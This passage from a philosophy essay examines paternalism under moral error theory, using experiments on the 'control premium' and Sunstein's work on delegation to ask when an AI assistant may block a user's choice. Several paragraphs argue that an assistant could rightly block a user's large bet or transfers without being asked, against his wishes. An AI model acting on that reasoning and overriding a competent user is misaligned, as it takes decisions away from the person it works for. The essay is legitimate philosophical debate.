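Mill's argument from development also has an empirical part and an evaluative part. People can test whether judgement grows only with use, but error theorists think there is no objective answer to his question of what a person who never used their judgement would be worth.

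Cofnas's conclusion that it may be appropriate to coerce less intelligent people is also a moral claim, so it is as untrue as the claim that everyone has a right to equal treatment. The remaining objections are that people resent a law that singles them out, and that voters who can't be sure how they would score on the test have reason to oppose such a law.

### What people will pay to decide for themselves

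Schroeder opens his article on paternalism with "No one wants to be treated like a child." He goes on to discuss why such treatment is wrong, but that sentence is about what people want, and it can be true even if there are no moral facts. Economists have measured how much people want to make their own decisions.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, put people in pairs. One member, the principal, could either choose a project and decide how much effort to pay for, with more effort making success more likely, or hand both decisions to her partner. Each principal stated the minimum effort her partner would have to put in before she would hand over. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her.

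Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. The researchers later showed the principal the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision to make, and measured the sure sum each was worth to her. If she cared only about money and risk, the two sums would be equal. On average, the gamble she had demanded for giving up control was worth about 17% more than the one she had when she kept it. Most principals wanted something extra to give up the decision.

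People may also keep control because they overrate themselves. To separate overconfidence from the wish for control, David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler briefly showed participants logic questions from their own quiz and from an anonymous partner's. Participants estimated the chance of a correct answer to each question. Then, with their estimates shown on the screen, they made several choices between receiving $20 if they got one of their own questions right and receiving $20 if their partner got one of his right.

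*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports that participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions. They would have done so in 56.4% if they had wanted only the money and believed their own estimates. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from these bets, a sacrifice economists call the control premium.

An earlier version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), has slightly different totals but describes how much participants differed. By the strictest count, 45 of the 69 participants whose choices followed a consistent rule gave up nothing for control, 18 gave up an average of $3.02 in expected winnings on a $20 prize, and six gave up money to avoid control. Most participants therefore showed no clear premium, and the average premium comes from a minority who showed a large one.

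The wish for control also depended on how much it reduced the chance of winning. When the two chances were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves in 65.8% of decisions, compared with the 53.8% their estimates implied. When the chances differed by more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet.

Students choosing between $20 bets are weak evidence about people choosing what to do with their savings, but the wish to decide for oneself does not seem limited to one country. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan that tested whether people value control because they don't want to depend on others, like power, or want to rely on themselves. Self-reliance was the only significant motive in both countries. This suggests that having software instead of an official block choices may not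 help much, since either would stop people from relying on themselves.

A small amount of control may satisfy some people. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could adjust the results slightly. If Daniel is like these people, he might accept an assistant that proposed a much smaller bet and let him change the amount a little, but resent one that cancelled his order.

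Control over one's own choices can also be useful. *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating* describes an experiment in which people worked better when they had a choice, beyond any benefit from getting the arrangement that suited them. The subjects also managed their own biases by choosing contracts that threatened them with a loss, so that they would work harder later. A legislator who counted only the errors he prevented would miss both effects.

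### Whether the wish for control is itself a bias

Conly could reply that people who pay to keep control are making another mistake. They end up poorer, often because they overestimate themselves.

Sometimes a choice does rest on a false belief. The psychologist Ellen Langer described an illusion of control, in which people believe they can influence events that depend on chance. Someone who pays more for a lottery ticket because they picked the numbers has a false belief, and would presumably pay less without it. Overconfidence is a similar false belief, and it explained part of what Owens and colleagues observed.

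The control premium is the preference for control that remained after accounting for participants' own estimates of the odds, so correcting false beliefs about the odds would not remove it. Wanting to decide for oneself, for its own sake, is an aim like any other, and a means paternalist takes aims as given. If Conly told people to stop wanting control because it costs them money, she would be ranking money above something they want, which is what she accuses perfectionists of doing.

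She would probably count the wish for control as one of people's aims, and Dworkin complains that this makes liberty "just one value among others". Under error theory, liberty can't objectively be more than that, though a person can still care about it above everything else. Dworkin mentions people who think a life with far more state coercion is not worth prolonging. For them, a law that used such coercion to add three years to their lives would not be a benefit.

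People can still misjudge how much they will mind losing control. Daniel might say he would pay $20,000 to keep the decision about his bet, then feel only relief a week after someone took it from him. The wish for control can also vary between occasions. If he asked for a block in January, he has shown that he doesn't want control over that decision in June, at least when he thinks about it calmly. So paternalists have to respect the wish for control if they are to serve people's own ends, but they can reasonably ask how strong it is and when it applies.

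### People who would rather not choose

The six participants who paid to avoid control are not unusual in wanting someone else to decide. Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, writes that people may want this because they are busy, know little about the subject, find the choice painful, fear regret, or enjoy leaving it to somebody else. Some are willing to pay a good deal to have someone else decide.

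Sunstein concludes that forcing people to choose when they would rather not is paternalistic if the reason is that choosing is good for them. "Nanny states forbid people from choosing," he writes, but they also forbid people from choosing not to choose. The same applies to AI assistants. Koralus wants AI that asks people questions and leaves the judgement to them. If Ruth asks her assistant to pick her electricity tariff and it keeps questioning her about her priorities to stop her judgement from weakening, it is overriding her wishes for her own good.

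The decision to delegate can also be a mistake. Present bias, for example, may lead someone to avoid learning about pensions because the effort comes now and the benefit in thirty years. But Sunstein sees no general reason to think that people err more in delegating than in choosing for themselves. He thinks that those who delegate may be especially likely to be right, because most people are overconfident.

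*Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (Sunstein, 2014) recommends asking people whether they want to choose or would prefer a default. Sunstein admits that even this question may annoy people who would rather get the default without being asked.

This limits what opponents of paternalism can infer from the control premium, because a rule against assistants ever deciding for people would defeat the aims of those who want them to. But it doesn't justify blocking people who have not asked to be blocked. Ruth decides to let an assistant pick her tariff and can take that decision back, whereas a block stops her from acting on a decision.

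### Non-interference as a convention

Even people who would like to control one another may do better under a rule that forbids it. Suppose two neighbours, Daniel and Ruth, each think the other's plans are foolish. Each would gain 1 unit from overruling the other, because watching a friend do something silly is upsetting, but would lose 4 from being overruled. If both interfere, each ends up 3 units worse off than if neither does.

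Each neighbour would still gain by interfering while the other held back, so both need a reason to keep the rule against interfering. If each expects the other to start interfering as soon as they do, breaking the rule gains them 1 once and loses them 3 every time afterwards. Neighbours who expect to go on living next to each other therefore have good reason not to interfere.

Mackie thought that people have to make morality rather than discover it, and that it is a device for serving human purposes. A rule of non-interference is one such device. Under that rule, "that's Ruth's decision" can be true in the same way that "you shouldn't speak with your mouth full" is true under the rules of etiquette. Her legal right to withdraw her pension is also a fact, since courts would enforce it. Shiffrin's premise that the decision belongs to Ruth therefore still holds as a claim about law and custom,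 but it can no longer explain why people should have that law or custom.

Error theorists disagree about how people should talk about such rules. Joyce suggests treating morality as a useful fiction. If Ruth thinks of meddling as simply wrong, she is less likely to talk herself into it when it seems harmless. Olson thinks people can keep their moral beliefs in everyday life and remember that those beliefs are false only when they do philosophy.

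People who made a rule of non-interference for their own benefit would probably want exceptions. Most would want a friend to take away antifreeze they were about to drink, the police to stop a payment to a scammer posing as their fiancé, and a bank to enforce a block they had asked for. Conly could argue that they would also benefit from an exception that allowed a ban on cigarettes, and whether she is right depends on how much present and future smokers would gain and lose. The rule doesn't exclude paternalism, but anyone who wants to add an exception has to show the others that they would benefit from it.

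The rule works less well between a user and a company. Daniel can make Ruth regret interfering in his affairs, but he can't overrule the company that runs his assistant. The company has a reason to follow the rule only if breaking it would lose customers to competitors or lead a court to penalize it.

### The price of overriding someone

The more a person wants to control their own choices, the stronger the objection to blocking one. Suppose Daniel would give up 10% of any sum at stake to make the decision himself. He wants to buy a $200 jacket, and his assistant knows for certain that he will never wear it and will end up $15 worse off than if he had kept his money. A block would save him $15 but take away control he values at $20, so it would leave him worse off by his own standards, even though he is wrong about the jacket.

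His wish to avoid interference is worth ten per cent of the amount at stake, or $9,000 for his $90,000 bet. If the bet would leave him $40,000 worse off on average, by his own standards, blocking it would leave him $31,000 better off. The wish that protects his small purchases from interference is therefore not enough to protect this bet, provided the assistant is right about what the bet is worth to him.

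Counting the wish for control can also change whether blocking people is better than warning them. In the earlier example, blocking the 650 flagged transfers gained $7.02 million, about $3.1 million more than warning people would have if half of those making a mistake heeded the warning. Blocking would still be better than warning unless the 650 people valued making the decision at more than about $4,700 each, and better than doing nothing unless they valued it at more than $10,800 each.

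If each transfer were for $50,000 and people valued control at 8% of the sum, the bottom of the range that Owens and colleagues found, control would be worth $4,000 to each person, and blocking would still be better than warning. At 15%, it would be worth $7,500, and warning would be better. Nobody knows whether the percentage stays the same when the stakes are thousands of dollars instead of twenty, so we can't tell from the experiments which policy would better serve people's aims.

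Parry's right would rule out counting either the $15 or the $40,000 once Daniel had rejected it, whereas weighing a person's objection against the benefit takes account of how much the person minds. A large gain in safety can outweigh one motorcyclist's casual dislike of helmets, but it may not outweigh another's hatred of being told how to ride.

Some people object to being overridden so strongly that no benefit could outweigh it. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood would not accept a transfusion in return for any number of extra years, and a person could feel the same about letting a company control their money. Overriding such a choice would never serve that person's aims. This protects them as completely as a right would, but the protection depends on what they want, so it does not extend to people who care less.

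A community might still adopt a simple rule that no assistant may block a competent adult who has not asked to be blocked. Its members might doubt that companies could work out each person's price, or fear that people would stop confiding in their assistants. In practice the rule might look just like a right, but people who kept it for these reasons would have cause to reconsider if assistants became much better at recognising mistakes and companies had to answer for their errors, whereas Parry's right would not change.
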